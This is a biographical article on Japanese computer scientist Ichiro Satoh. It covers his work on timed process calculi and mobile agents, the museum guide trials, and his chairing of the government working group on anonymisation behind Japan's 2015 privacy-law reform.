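# Ichiro Satoh: career, distributed-systems research and work as a Japanese government adviser

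## Education, university posts and the move to the National Institute of Informatics

Ichiro Satoh (佐藤一郎) is a Japanese computer scientist and a professor at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo. Satoh works on distributed systems, in which several computers communicate over a network to do one job. Satoh also advises the Japanese government on personal data and chaired a technical working group on anonymisation in 2013–2014. This advisory work later extended to AI.

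A systems researcher has a natural place in that debate because data protection law depends heavily on whether someone can trace a record back to a person, which depends on what a computer can do with the record after joining it to others. *個人情報からプライバシーへ* ("From personal information to privacy"), a 2021 issue of NII's magazine *NII Today*, explains that data may not count as personal information when one organisation hands it over but can point to an individual once the recipient matches it with other data. For the same issue, Satoh answered questions on what Japan's revised privacy law required of academics and joined a round table on governance.

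Japanese ministries and the Cabinet use expert panels to consider such questions. Officials invite professors, lawyers, business people and consumer representatives to join. They also supply the papers and act as the secretariat. The panel's report then informs a bill or guidelines. If a question is too technical for the full panel, a smaller working group of specialists may take it on. Members keep their ordinary jobs, so a computer scientist can advise the government while remaining a full-time researcher.

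Satoh's regular job is at NII, an inter-university research institute that serves researchers at every university in Japan. According to NII's handbook, *平成29年度 要覧* (2017), the country had 19 such institutes, which offered equipment, data and materials that a single university would struggle to maintain. NII does research in computer and information science and also runs SINET, the network that connects Japanese universities. NII reported in its *2025 要覧* (2025) that SINET served more than 1,000 universities and research institutions, and that the institute had four research divisions and 16 research centres.

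NII has no undergraduates. Its professors teach through SOKENDAI, the Graduate University for Advanced Studies, which places its doctoral students in national research institutes. NII runs SOKENDAI's informatics course, and many NII professors therefore hold a second title there, as Satoh has done.

### Keio University and formal models of time

Satoh, in *About me*, a Japanese-language CV on NII's research server, lists three degrees from Keio University, a private university in Tokyo. The first, in 1991, was in electrical engineering. Satoh then moved to computer science, finished the master's course in 1993 and received a doctorate in engineering in 1996. (The CV calls the master's course the "first-half doctoral course", a common Japanese name for the two years that come before three years of doctoral study.)

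From 1993 to 1996 Satoh held a DC1 fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a national funding body. Applicants compete nationally for DC1 fellowships, which support students for three years from the first year of the doctoral course, with a stipend that lets them do research full time.

Satoh's doctoral thesis, *Time and Asynchrony in Distributed Computing*, is dated February 1996. It came at the end of five years of work on one problem, most of it with Mario Tokoro, who held posts at both Keio and Sony Computer Science Laboratory. Satoh's list of publications, *論文リスト*, dates their first joint presentation, on a model of real-time concurrent computation, to March 1991, the last month of Satoh's undergraduate course. The entry *Ichiro Satoh* in dblp, an independent computer science bibliography, lists six conference papers by the two between 1992 and 1995.

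These papers use a process calculus, a kind of algebra for programs that run side by side. It has a few symbols for basic steps, such as sending a message, receiving one or choosing between two actions, and rules for what can happen next. One can then prove things about a program much as one proves things about an equation. The best-known early example, Robin Milner's Calculus of Communicating Systems (CCS), describes the order of events but not how long they take. Satoh and Tokoro presented their first timed version, RtCCS (for "real-time CCS"), in 1992.

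A small invented case shows why duration matters. A client program sends a request to a server and waits for the reply. If none comes within three units of time, the client starts again. In the style of a timed calculus one can write this as

Client = send request, then ⟨receive reply and finish, Client⟩₃

where the brackets mean "do the first thing within 3 units, otherwise do the second". Suppose that one server needs two units to prepare a reply and another needs five. A calculus without time treats the two servers as the same, since both accept a request and then send a reply. With time in the model they come apart. The client gets its answer from the fast server. With the slow one, the client gives up at time 3 and tries to send a second request. If a message can pass only when both sides are ready for it (synchronous communication), the two programs are now stuck: from time 5 the server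 is offering a reply, the client is offering a request, and neither is ready to receive.

If the network holds messages until the recipient collects them (asynchronous communication), the deadlock disappears. The client sends its second request, goes back to waiting and receives the late reply at time 5, while the server is left with a surplus request. The outcome therefore depends on both time and asynchrony, which both appear in the thesis title.

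A further difficulty is that a distributed system has no single clock. If the server's reply takes 2.8 seconds, a client that waits three seconds will receive it. But a client whose clock runs ten per cent fast will reach "three seconds" after about 2.73, and will give up just too early. Satoh and Tokoro dealt with clocks of this kind in a 1993 conference paper on distributed objects, and again in a Japanese journal article, *Modeling Distributed Processes with Local Time* (1994). (An object, in programming, is a unit that bundles data with the operations on it.)

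The work fitted a larger programme at Keio. Tokoro and Takashio's *A Real-Time Object Architecture for Large Scale Distributed Systems*, the summary of a national grant for 1994–1996, lists real-time computing and process calculus among its keywords.

During the doctorate, Satoh was a visiting researcher in 1994–1995 at the Grenoble research centre of Rank Xerox, the European arm of Xerox. During that stay, Satoh presented the workshop paper *Time and Asynchrony in Interactions among Distributed Real-Time Processes* with Jean-Marc Andreoli and Remo Pareschi in Geneva in December 1994. The 1995 conference paper with Tokoro has almost the same title, and the thesis title is a shortened form of it.

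### Ochanomizu University and PRESTO

In 1996 Satoh joined the department of information sciences at Ochanomizu University, a national women's university in Tokyo, as a *joshu* (助手). This was then the lowest rank of the regular academic staff, with a legal duty to assist the professors, but it was a normal first post for someone with a new doctorate. In 1998 Satoh became *jokyōju* (助教授), one step below full professor. The title is usually translated as "associate professor", which fits the rank better than the more literal "assistant professor". In 2007 Japan replaced it with *junkyōju* (准教授), which drops the reference to assisting.

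Satoh continued the formal work for a while without Tokoro. In *Speed-Sensitive Orders for Communicating Processes*, written at Ochanomizu, he proposed two calculi, one for synchronous and one for asynchronous communication, and defined an ordering for each. The orderings rank programs that behave alike by how fast they run, so the two-unit server in the example above would rank above the five-unit one. Satoh meant them for performance analysis. An engineer replacing a component with a faster one needs to know that the two do the same job and that the new one is quicker. In 1997 and 1998 Satoh applied similar algebra to the optimisation of parallel programs.

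By then Satoh's research was shifting to mobile agents, which are running programs that can move from one computer to another. Satoh presented a system for them in March 1998, and they became Satoh's main research subject for the next decade. The courses on the CV reflect both interests: theory of computation at Keio, and operating systems and a systems programming laboratory at Ochanomizu.

From 1999 to 2002 Satoh also held a side appointment in PRESTO (さきがけ研究21), a programme of the Japan Science and Technology Corporation, a government funding agency. PRESTO funds individual researchers, usually early in their careers, to pursue their own project for about three years within a broad theme. Satoh's theme was "information and knowledge". Satoh kept the appointment through a change of employer.

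### NII, SOKENDAI and four awards

Satoh moved to NII in 2001, a year after it was founded, as an associate professor in its software research division. In 2002 he also became an associate professor at SOKENDAI. NII's *Satoh Ichiro*, an entry in the national database of research grants, lists both Ochanomizu and NII as host institutions for a 2000–2002 project on mobile objects and distributed transactions. In 2006, ten years after his doctorate, he became full professor at both NII and SOKENDAI. His NII chair was in the architecture science division, which covers networks, software and computer hardware.

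Satoh's CV lists four awards, three of which can be matched to particular works in his publication list. The Information Processing Society of Japan gave him its paper award for fiscal 1995. The article, written with Tokoro and published in November 1994, used process algebra to define precisely what programs in a real-time object-oriented language do. The next two awards were for work on mobile agents from 1998. The Japan Society for Software Science and Technology gave its Takahashi award for fiscal 1998 to a conference paper on how agents can contain other agents and travel with them. The Information Processing Society's Yamashita award for fiscal 1999 was for the system Satoh had presented that March.

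The fourth is the science minister's Young Scientists' Prize for fiscal 2006, for researchers under 40. Satoh does not tie it to a single paper. His publication list also includes a best paper award from a 2007 conference on internet applications, for a framework for processing documents as they move through a network. That award is not on his CV, perhaps only because the CV is old, as the latest committee posts on it are from 2006.

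### The change of division in 2017

The CV is also out of date on Satoh's division at NII. It lists him in the architecture division, but the grants database lists him there only up to 2016, and in the information and society research division (情報社会相関研究系) from 2017 to 2025. NII's current pages match the database.

The two divisions do rather different work. NII describes the information and society division as a meeting point between information technology and the human and social sciences, and lists its fields as including privacy protection, new methods of anonymisation, data governance and data policy. Because the move came three years after the working group on anonymisation finished, it can look like a change of profession.

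Satoh's position in the institute moved towards policy, but the grants suggest that most of the funded research stayed in computer systems. Satoh leads 17 of the 19 projects in the database, and all of those 17 that began after 2017 are in that field. One, from 2020 to 2022, studied how separate computers can reach agreement by a process modelled on synchronised vibration. Another, due to run from 2023 to 2026, uses biological mechanisms to manage large sensor networks. The exception is a 2022–2024 project on opening administrative data to academic research, in which Satoh took part under Daiji Kawaguchi of the University of Tokyo.

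Satoh later led two projects that returned to the subject of the thesis, this time using hardware. The first, in 2008–2010, was on information systems built around chip-scale atomic clocks. The second, in 2016–2019, combined atomic clocks with memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Machines with their own atomic clocks drift out of sync far less, which reduces the problem of local time that Satoh and Tokoro had treated mathematically in the 1990s.

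In April 2026, NII's *Information and Society Research Division* page listed Satoh as "Professor" with no management post, though it listed such posts for several colleagues. Isao Echizen was the division's director. NII's *Directory of Faculty and Staff* still listed Satoh in the division in July.

Ichiro Satoh is easily confused with others at NII who have similar names. The vice director-general named Satoh on NII's *Executives (related to research)* page in November 2025 was Shin'ichi Satoh (佐藤真一), of the digital content and media division. Hiroyuki Sato (佐藤周行), who heads NII's centre for trust and digital identity, belongs to the architecture division, Ichiro Satoh's former division. The characters of Ichiro Satoh's given name, 一郎, identify him in Japanese documents, but an English text that gives only the surname can mislead.

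Satoh still publishes in his original field. By 2025, dblp listed 145 conference papers and 29 journal articles under his name, and his papers that year were about software-defined networks and the timing of measurements in sensor networks. A grant running from 2025 to 2027 is for software that would let low-orbit communication satellites serve as data centres.

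## Research on moving programs and location-aware services

Satoh began working on mobile agents, which are programs that move between computers, in 1998 and continued for almost two decades. They usually follow fixed instructions, unlike today's AI agents, which use a language model to choose their actions and normally don't need to move between computers.

Research on mobile agents grew rapidly in the mid-1990s after the American company General Magic released Telescript, the first commercial mobile-agent system. General Magic intended its agents to travel through a network, collecting information and buying things for their owners.

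### How a program moves

Every computer on an agent's route must already have a runtime system, software that receives agents, runs them and sends them on. The computers may have different processors and operating systems, so most mobile agents run on a virtual machine, a layer of software that hides those differences. Java comes with one, and many research groups built their systems in it from about 1997.

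In *Mobile Agent Technology*, a 2001 survey for NII's journal, Satoh divides a move into five steps:

1. The runtime system pauses the agent.
2. It turns the agent's current state into bytes, which programmers call serialisation, and packs them with the program code.
3. It sends the package over the network.
4. The runtime system at the other end unpacks the bytes and rebuilds the agent.
5. The agent starts running again.

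A running Java program's state includes its objects and their variables, held in an area of memory called the heap; the temporary variables of the running procedure, held in another area called the stack; and a program counter, which marks the next instruction. Java's standard serialisation copies objects but leaves out the stack and the program counter. Satoh used it for both his MobileSpaces system and a later museum guide, so agents in these systems arrived with their code and their objects' variables, but with no record of the line they had reached.

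Suppose an agent is counting faulty printers in an office. When the agent moves, it keeps the total only if it is stored in one of the agent's object variables, because temporary variables inside the counting procedure are lost. Before the agent leaves, the runtime system lets it stop its activities and close any open files or windows. When the agent arrives, the runtime system calls a procedure that the programmer has written for that moment, and the agent continues from there.

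Telescript and Agent Tcl, a system from Dartmouth College, did carry the stack and the program counter, so a program could resume at the next line. This is easier for the programmer, but Satoh noted that many developers had found the simpler method good enough. An agent controls when it moves, so it can first copy anything important into its object variables. Under either method, it also has to close files before a move and open others afterwards, so it cannot always just continue from where it stopped.

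### When it pays to send the program

Mobile agents were attractive mainly because they could reduce delay. A program that consults a distant database normally sends a request, waits for the reply and sends another, whereas an agent crosses the network once and then works where the data is stored.

In a hypothetical example, each remote request over a slow link takes 0.2 seconds, so *n* requests take 0.2*n* seconds. Sending an agent takes 3 seconds each way, including packing and unpacking. Once the agent arrives, each request takes 0.001 seconds, so its total is 6 + 0.001*n* seconds.

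For 10 requests, the remote method takes 2 seconds and the agent takes just over 6. The two take the same time at about 30 requests. For 500 requests, the remote method takes 100 seconds and the agent takes 6.5.

A fast network also favors remote requests over the agent. If a remote request takes 0.005 seconds, 500 of them take 2.5 seconds, while an agent that needs 1.5 seconds each way would take 3.5 seconds in total. Even on the slow link, the agent can be slower if the program knows all its questions in advance, because the program can send them in a single message. If the answers are short, that takes little longer than one request. Agents are most useful when each question depends on the previous answer.

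Satoh also gave reasons that had less to do with speed. Once an agent has left, its home computer can disconnect, which mattered when wireless links were unreliable and many people paid for telephone connections by the minute. An agent can filter or compress data before bringing it back, or leave a computer that is about to shut down and continue elsewhere. Moving programs also had a link to Satoh's doctoral work on real-time systems. Delays inside one computer vary much less than delays across a network, so it is easier to work out whether a program will meet its deadlines when its communicating parts are on the same machine.

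### Hostile agents and hostile hosts

A computer that accepts agents runs other people's programs, and a hostile program might read private files. The usual defence in 2001 was to restrict the virtual machine, for example by blocking access to files and the network. Programs in machine code need stricter checks because one bad instruction can damage the whole system. Satoh described two approaches from other researchers. In proof-carrying code, the program comes with a safety proof that the host can check. In software fault isolation, the host rewrites the program to add checks around risky operations.

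A hostile host can also attack an agent. If an agent carries its owner's electronic money to make purchases, the computer it visits could steal the money or change the information the agent has collected. This is harder to prevent because the host runs the agent and has access to everything the agent needs to run. Encryption can protect an agent in transit, but the host has to decrypt an ordinary program before running it. Satoh described hostile hosts as a subject of growing research interest and did not offer a solution.

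Satoh's own systems guarded mainly against hostile agents. MobileSpaces used Java's built-in restrictions and simple authentication, and Satoh left many other security features for a later version. The museum guide added Kerberos, a standard way to prove identity without sending a password over the network. Hostile hosts were less of a concern in the museum, where Satoh had set up the computers himself.

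### AgentSpace and MobileSpaces

*MobileAgent Systems* (Satoh, 2002) offered two Java systems for download with their source code. AgentSpace was the more conventional. Its sample programs covered many of the uses in the 2001 survey, which range from searching remote databases to maintaining network equipment. For instance, an office form could be an agent that changes its route when the person due to handle it is away. An agent could also deliver the software for a new communication protocol to a computer, so people could use the protocol before it became a standard.

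In *MobileSpaces* (2000), Satoh proposed letting agents contain other agents, which could contain others in turn. When an agent moves, everything inside it moves too. In most other systems, each agent was a separate unit, and programmers could not combine several into a larger one.

One application was electronic mail. The letter was an agent that contained a text agent and a picture agent, each with the program needed to display or edit its own contents, so the recipient could open the letter without having the right word processor or image viewer.

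When agents are nested, an outer agent can control all the agents inside it, but an inner agent can use only the services of the agent immediately around it and of any outer agents that never move. Without this restriction, an agent three levels down might depend on a service at the top level and lose it as soon as the agent in between moved away.

Satoh also built much of MobileSpaces out of agents. A small core ran the agents, serialised them and kept track of which was inside which, while other agents did the rest. To travel to another computer, an agent moved into a "transmitter" agent, which packed it and sent it to a matching transmitter there. To save itself to disk, it moved into a "storage" agent. Satoh wrote transmitters for several protocols, including the one used for email, and the system could switch between them when the network changed. An administrator could therefore add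 or replace parts of the system while it was running, although a replacement agent could not take over the old one's data.

In Satoh's tests, moving an agent into another agent on the same computer took 5 milliseconds, and moving it between two computers took 30. The computers had 300 MHz Pentium II processors and a 10-megabit network, and the agent was only 1.5 kilobytes after compression. At that speed, the data needs little more than a millisecond to cross the network. Most of the 30 milliseconds must therefore have been spent on packing, checking, connecting and unpacking. This fixed overhead makes agents a poor choice for small jobs.

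### Software that follows people

From the early 2000s, Satoh applied mobile agents to ubiquitous computing, which puts computers and sensors into everyday places and objects. If a sensor detects that someone has entered a room, a computer there can offer that person's own services. But a small computer in a wall or display cannot hold software for everyone who might walk in. With mobile agents, the software can arrive with the person and leave afterwards.

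Nested agents were also a natural way to describe a building, since a person is in a room, the room is on a floor and the floor is in the building. Satoh's *A Location Model for Pervasive Computing Environments* (2005) represents these relations as a tree in which each person, object or space can have its own piece of running software. The journal version, *A location model for smart environments*, came out in 2007. His *Context-Aware Services for Groups of People* (2011) calls these pieces of software "virtual counterparts".

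For example, suppose a woman carries her laptop from room 301 to room 302. In the tree, the laptop's counterpart is inside hers, and hers is inside room 301's. When a sensor detects her in room 302, the system moves her counterpart into that room's, and the laptop's moves with it. If another computer is responsible for room 302, the software moves to that computer. Computers and services also have places in the tree, so a program with a message for her can look for a screen in the same room. Several computers can manage the tree together, so the system doesn't need a central machine.

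The model described only where things were and where their software should go. Satoh also developed a complete system for running services in museums.

### The museum trials

Satoh tested the system for two weeks at the Museum of Nature and Human Activities in Hyogo, in western Japan. *Context-Aware Deployment of Services in Public Spaces* (2008) explains why he used fixed screens when many other projects gave visitors handheld guides. The handhelds were expensive to lend out, staff had to keep charging them, and visitors tended to look at them more than at the exhibits.

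The trial put a screen and a radio receiver at each of four spots, in front of a stuffed bear, deer, raccoon dog and wild boar. Each visitor wore a pendant containing an active RFID tag, a small transmitter that broadcasts an identification number every second. When visitors joined, an operator entered their interests and route and created an agent for them, which appeared on the screens as a cartoon owl. The pendants came in five colours, and the owl's colour matched the pendant so that visitors could tell which owl was theirs.

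When a visitor reached the deer, the receiver there detected the tag. A directory server then found the visitor's agent and sent a command to move it to the deer's computer. The agent played a seven-second opening animation, up to 40 seconds about the animal and a five-second ending, then showed the way to the next spot. If two visitors arrived together, their agents could take turns.

The opening animation began within two seconds of a visitor's arrival. Satoh's *Mobile Agent-based Context-aware Services* (2010) reports separate measurements on three networked computers. Finding an agent and sending it the command took 420 milliseconds. Moving the agent took 41 milliseconds when it was almost empty (5 kilobytes) and 490 milliseconds when it carried content (1.2 megabytes).

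Visitors controlled the guide by walking. On one route, they chose the next topic, such as feeding or footprints, by going to one of two spots. On the other, they answered quiz questions by going to the animal they thought was the answer. Both routes went round the four spots two or three times. Each spot had five pieces of content, so a second visit could show something new.

More than 60 individuals or groups took part each day, mostly families or groups of friends aged 7 to 16. Over 95 per cent gave positive feedback. This suggests that people enjoyed the guide, but the 2008 paper has no comparison group or quiz scores to show whether they learned more from it than they would have from ordinary labels. Satoh wrote in 2010 that evaluating users was not the paper's aim.

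The trial is better evidence that the system could work outside a laboratory. Satoh installed it by himself in one day while the museum was closed. Curators with no specialist knowledge could then change the content by dragging and dropping items on a screen, even while visitors were using the guide.

The sensors sometimes missed a tag, which made a visitor's stay at an exhibit look shorter than it was. Satoh therefore did not use the length of a stay to choose content, although curators did use these records of people's movements, which carry privacy risks, to judge which exhibits held people's attention. He considered it worse for a sensor to place someone at the wrong exhibit, because other visitors would then get a service meant for that person. He also found that too much entertainment could distract preschool children from the animals, and concluded that the agents should have only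 a supporting role.

Satoh's publication list also includes a 2008 article in Japanese on a museum field test of the location model. He worked with Fusako Kusunoki and others on SoundSpot, a museum audio guide that plays sound in a small area. SoundSpot was part of a 2004–2007 project led by Hiroshi Mizoguchi of Tokyo University of Science.

### What replaced mobile agents, and later research

Mobile agents never came into wide use. Telescript failed commercially, and Satoh acknowledged in 2001 that people said the technology had no "killer application", a use valuable enough to make people adopt it. He nevertheless reported that mobile agents were expected to become essential infrastructure for a networked society.

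Instead, most online services kept their programs on servers and let other computers send requests to them. Web browsers do download JavaScript programs, and cloud companies copy containers, which package a program with the software it needs, to machines that have room. But these programs normally start afresh when they arrive. Data centres can also move a whole virtual machine while it is running, and management software decides where it goes. Cloud customers still have to trust the host, but the host is a company they have chosen rather than a series of unknown computers.

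The last of Satoh's paper titles in dblp to mention mobile agents are from 2016, by which time he was also writing about cloud computing and edge data processing. Edge processing handles data close to the sensors that produce it, so that less of it has to travel to a distant data centre. The reasoning is much the same as for mobile agents, because it can be more efficient to move the program to the data. Several of these papers, published from 2013 to 2024, use MapReduce, a method that splits a large job into pieces, processes them on separate computers and combines the results.

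In 2004, Satoh began using ideas from biology to develop software that could reorganise itself across a network as conditions changed. Some papers drew on the way cells move, and others on cellular differentiation, the process by which cells with the same genes take on different jobs. NII's grants database lists projects on self-organising and adaptive systems in 2006–2009 and 2012–2015. Between 2014 and 2016, Satoh and Jingtao Sun published work on systems that adapt by moving their components from one computer to another.

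From 2011 to 2014 Satoh wrote about carbon credits, which let one party sell a reduction in greenhouse gas emissions to another. He proposed using radio tags, like those in the museum pendants, to handle credits for goods and make small trades practical.

Satoh also worked on distributed agreement, the problem of getting separate computers to settle on the same value even if some fail or messages arrive late. A 2016–2018 grant funded research on blockchains, which use such agreement to keep a shared record. The 2020–2022 project on synchronised vibration took a different approach to the same problem.

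The two most recent projects continue these themes. The sensor-network project (2023–2026) applies the biological approach to management without central control. In the satellite project (2025–2027), the data centres themselves would move. A low-orbit satellite passes over any one place in minutes, so a service for a fixed area would have to transfer its work from one satellite to the next. This problem is close to the one Satoh began with in 1998.

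## How Satoh came to chair a government working group on anonymisation

In 2013 many Japanese companies held a lot of personal data, such as purchase histories and records of train journeys, and wanted to use it for new purposes or sell it to other companies. The APPI normally required each person's consent before a company could pass on their personal information. There were exceptions, such as for emergencies and outside contractors, but a company that wanted to sell data it had collected for another purpose usually had to ask all its customers for consent. The Cabinet Office (2014) called this a considerable burden.

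Companies did not need consent for data that was not personal information, but it was hard to tell which data that was. The Act, passed in 2003, covered information that identified a living person, either alone or when "easily" matched with other information. Matching became easier as search tools improved and more data went online, so data outside the Act in 2003 might be covered ten years later, even though the wording had not changed.

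In July 2013 the railway company JR East supplied travel records from its Suica fare cards for analysis. Hiroshi Nakagawa of the University of Tokyo recalled in *Technical Problem of Anonymity for Real Society Application* (2014) that there were many objections to sharing the data with other businesses through Hitachi. JR East suspended sales of the data and asked outside experts to review the matter. They published their interim findings in February 2014 as JR East's *Suica に関するデータの社外への提供について* (2014) ("On providing Suica data outside the company").

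Businesses were already complaining about unclear rules. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had consulted on a draft report about personal data in May 2013 and received 17 comments. In one of them, the Japan Association of New Economy (JANE) objected that the draft did not make clear which data needed protection or what harm this was meant to prevent.

### The panel and Satoh's account of joining it

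On 14 June 2013 the Cabinet adopted a national IT strategy that promised to promote the use of big data and clarify the rules on personal data. A new expert panel took on this work under the IT Strategic Headquarters, a Cabinet body headed by the prime minister. Masao Horibe, a scholar of privacy law, chaired the panel in 2013, and Katsuya Uga of the University of Tokyo had become chair by May 2014. Satoh was a member of the panel and chaired its Technical Working Group.

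In the May 2014 issue of *NII Today*, the journalist Akio Hoshi asked Satoh how he had come to hold the two posts. Satoh answered that any system for protecting or using personal data depends closely on technology, so he had joined the panel as a specialist in informatics. He became involved in the working group at the same time. He did not say who had chosen him as its chair.

There is no record of earlier government work by Satoh on personal data. In a lecture on 30 May 2014, he introduced himself as a specialist in operating systems and middleware and listed no government posts except these two. He also mentioned a study group on data involving many parties, which the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) supported, but gave no date for it. Others had more experience in the field. Eiko Sekiguchi's doctoral thesis (2024) shows that Horibe had led the communications ministry's study.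 It also lists Ryoji Mori alongside Satoh for the Technical Working Group, and Mori had held a similar role in a METI group.

Satoh's field was nevertheless relevant. In the lecture he described big data as a combination of distributed systems, databases and statistical analysis. He also said he took part because he thought engineers should help design the rules. As an engineer he wanted technology to solve the problems it had created, but he had accepted that it often could not do so alone.

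### Singling someone out and knowing who they are

The panel asked the working group two questions. The first was how far a company had to anonymise data before it stopped being personal information under the existing Act. The second was how companies should handle anonymised data if parliament changed the law. The first question stemmed from a request by the government's Regulatory Reform Council, which wanted a standard that would let companies use and resell data freely without consent.

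In its report of 10 December 2013, the working group began by distinguishing two ideas that people often confused. *Shikibetsu* (識別), roughly "singling out", means knowing that information is about one particular person, without necessarily knowing who. *Tokutei* (特定), roughly "identifying", means knowing who that person is. Nakagawa, who was critical of other parts of the report, thought these definitions were a great advance because they made clear what anonymisation had to achieve.

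In an invented example, a shop removes its customers' names and sells this table:

| Code | Born | Sex | Ward | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 1979 | F | Chiyoda | Bread | Sleeping tablets |
| 72 | 1979 | M | Chiyoda | Coffee | Newspaper |
| 73 | 1984 | F | Chuo | Eye drops | Nicotine patches |
| 74 | 1984 | F | Chuo | Tea | Magazine |

A running club has put its members' details online:

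| Name | Born | Sex | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoki | 1979 | F | Chiyoda |
| Baba | 1984 | F | Chuo |

Each row of the shop's table singles out one customer, but the table alone does not identify anyone. If the buyer knows that Aoki and Baba are among the four customers, the buyer learns that Aoki takes sleeping tablets, because only row 71 fits her. Baba's row could be 73 or 74.

Baba has some protection because two people share her details. A table has *k*-anonymity if at least *k* people share each such combination. If the shop deleted the column for sex, rows 71 and 72 would also look alike, and the whole table would have *k* = 2. But a colleague who saw Baba buy eye drops on Monday could still pick out row 73 and find out about the nicotine patches. To prevent this, the shop would have to blur the purchases too, which are what the data's buyer is paying for.

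Nakagawa used a similar argument to explain why the working group could not give the council its standard. Nobody can foresee every dataset that a buyer might have, so any column might help to identify someone. Satoh later gave the example of a company that rounds ages down to the decade, which hides most customers but not one who is the only customer in their nineties. He also told *NII Today* that even without names and telephone numbers, date of birth, sex and postcode identify a person in 70 to 80 per cent of cases.

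The working group concluded that no general method could anonymise every kind of personal information while keeping it useful. NIFTY (2015), an internet company, quoted the accompanying qualification that anonymisation was not impossible case by case, if the technique suited the data and its purpose. European regulators soon took much the same view, acknowledging in April 2014 that no single solution fitted every case, according to Bloomberg Law's *The EU Article 29 Working Party’s Opinion on Privacy and Anonymity* (2014).

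There was also no safe value of *k*. Satoh asked Katsumi Takahashi, a working group member from the telecommunications company NTT, whether one existed. Takahashi replied that some data might carry little risk even at *k* = 1, and that society would have to settle on suitable values through practice.

Blurring can also harm people it is supposed to protect. Nakagawa imagined three men, one of whom had visited a moneylender, whose records looked alike after processing. An employer who saw the data could not tell which man it was and might suspect all three. Satoh raised the same problem with location data. If a system hides people by reporting only the area they are in, they may avoid areas with places or residents they do not want to be linked with. He feared this could divide cities.

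### Less processing, with rules for the recipient

The working group proposed to let companies share data that still carried some risk, as long as the law forbade recipients to identify anyone. It based this on three conditions from the US Federal Trade Commission. A company must take reasonable steps to de-identify its data, promise publicly not to re-identify it, and contractually require recipients to do the same.

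The council had hoped that anonymised data would fall outside the APPI, but the proposal would keep it inside, in a new category that did not require consent. Matsumoto of the security company Secom, who had submitted material to the working group, jokingly called its answers to the panel "cold" in a talk in January 2014, but he agreed that Japan needed a way to share data that still carried some privacy risk. *IT総合戦略本部「パーソナルデータに関する検討会」第5回(2013.12.10)について* (2013) records that the panel approved a reform policy on these lines on the day of the report.

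In May 2014 the working group filled in the details in another report, which the government's data catalogue lists as a document submitted by Satoh. It gave the new category the provisional name "data with reduced personal identifiability". In his lecture, Satoh explained the processing using an imaginary customer with his own name. The company replaces "Ichiro Satoh" with a temporary number, cuts the address to Chiyoda ward, reduces the date of birth to a year, and deletes fingerprints and passport numbers. It can keep records of ordinary purchases, such as a newspaper or a bottle of cola, but has to disguise distinctive ones, such as a haute couture dress.

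Journeys need different treatment because they often begin or end at home or work. Satoh suggested cutting off both ends of each journey, changing the temporary numbers often so that nobody could assemble a long history, and using larger areas where there were fewer people. The company would also tell an independent regulator how it had processed the data and who was receiving it.

The rules for recipients also made up for a shortage of experts. Satoh thought anonymisation was harder than data analysis because protecting data requires knowing how an analyst might attack it. Training enough people would take years, so the working group designed a system that did not rely on every company anonymising data perfectly.

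The report also dealt with data on the edge of the legal definition, which the panel's officials provisionally called "quasi-personal information". The working group looked for identifiers that belonged to a person or something closely connected with them, referred to only one person or thing, were shared between businesses or services, and were hard for the user to change or switch off. Its examples included passport and credit card numbers, email addresses, device serial numbers, fingerprints, DNA and gait. It left out IPv4 addresses, the older type of internet address, because many users may have the same one at different times. It also thought it reasonable to leave out browser cookies if users could reset them or opt out.

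The working group could not find a technical rule for travel histories. Whether a travel history identifies someone depends on how long it is and how precise the times and places are. Satoh pointed out that even a single location can be enough if it is accurate and recorded at two in the morning, because the person is probably at home.

### Objections from business and from other engineers

According to Nakagawa, the IT industry objected that the December 2013 report would discourage companies from using personal data. In May 2014 Yahoo told the *Nikkei* newspaper that the panel's discussions might greatly affect online advertising and marketing. Business groups also asked for lighter processing and looser rules.

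Satoh replied in the lecture that consent was the normal requirement and that a company excused from it should expect strict conditions. He called the new category a powerful drug with serious side effects. He argued that if Japanese companies could sell poorly processed data, customers would prefer foreign companies that asked for consent. Buyers would also be wary, because they could receive identifying details without noticing and would face more damage if the data leaked. He also thought self-regulation was unsuitable because misuse would be hard to detect.

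Some business groups wanted Japan to copy the United States, which had no single law like the APPI. The same groups opposed letting individuals go to court to see their data. Satoh considered these demands contradictory. American companies face looser rules in advance but a greater risk of lawsuits afterwards.

Security researchers at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) thought the protection too narrow. In July 2014, they noted that the working group had examined only the harm from identifying a person. An advertising network can follow one browser from site to site and treat its user differently without learning a name. The December 2013 report had defined this as singling out without identifying. The working group had said that it could not settle the issue on technical grounds and had called for a separate examination, but AIST complained that the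 panel never did one.

AIST also thought the rules could cover harmless data. The working group had set a minimum level of processing for the new category, but no level at which data would be safe enough to leave it. Anyone who received a list of individual sales with each buyer's age group and sex, but no number linking one person's purchases, might therefore face needless duties. AIST asked for an upper threshold. The criticism was fair, but such a threshold would have been hard to write because there was no general test for anonymity.

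Matsumoto and Nakagawa both wanted to rely less on how anonymous the data was. Matsumoto proposed judging the whole transfer, including how sensitive the data was and how trustworthy the recipient was. Nakagawa preferred to give people the right to see and delete their data, which he thought would reassure them more than *k*-anonymity with a *k* of five or less.

### What became law in 2015

The government approved a bill on 10 March 2015 and parliament passed it that September. Satoh explained the resulting law in a May 2016 article for operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve business decisions and often work with customer data.

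The law adopted the working group's central idea. Companies may share "anonymously processed information" without consent, but neither they nor the recipients may try to identify the people in it. Satoh stressed that the processing reduces the chance of identification but does not eliminate it. The law's definition sounds stricter, requiring that the processed information cannot identify a specific individual and that nobody can restore the original. The law left the PPC to set the processing standards.

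It dropped quasi-personal information as a separate category and added "individual identification codes" to the definition of personal information, leaving the list of codes to a Cabinet order. Fingerprint data, face recognition patterns, DNA and passport numbers were candidates in 2016. Satoh still expected people to judge email addresses case by case, although the working group had put them on its list. His own address was personal information because it gave his first name and his institute, but a random string at a free email service might not be.

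Reporting to the regulator also changed. According to NIFTY's summary of the amended law, a company must publish the types of information it has anonymised and tell the recipient that the data is anonymously processed. The summary does not mention having to tell the regulator who the recipient is. Satoh saw a basic weakness in the public not knowing who receives the data, because people are then unlikely to find out if a recipient illegally identifies them.

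The reform left the harm that AIST had described largely unaddressed. In its 2014 outline, the government deferred the study of profiling, the use of data to infer a person's interests or behaviour. Sekiguchi found that Japan still had no specific rules on profiling after the 2021 revision.

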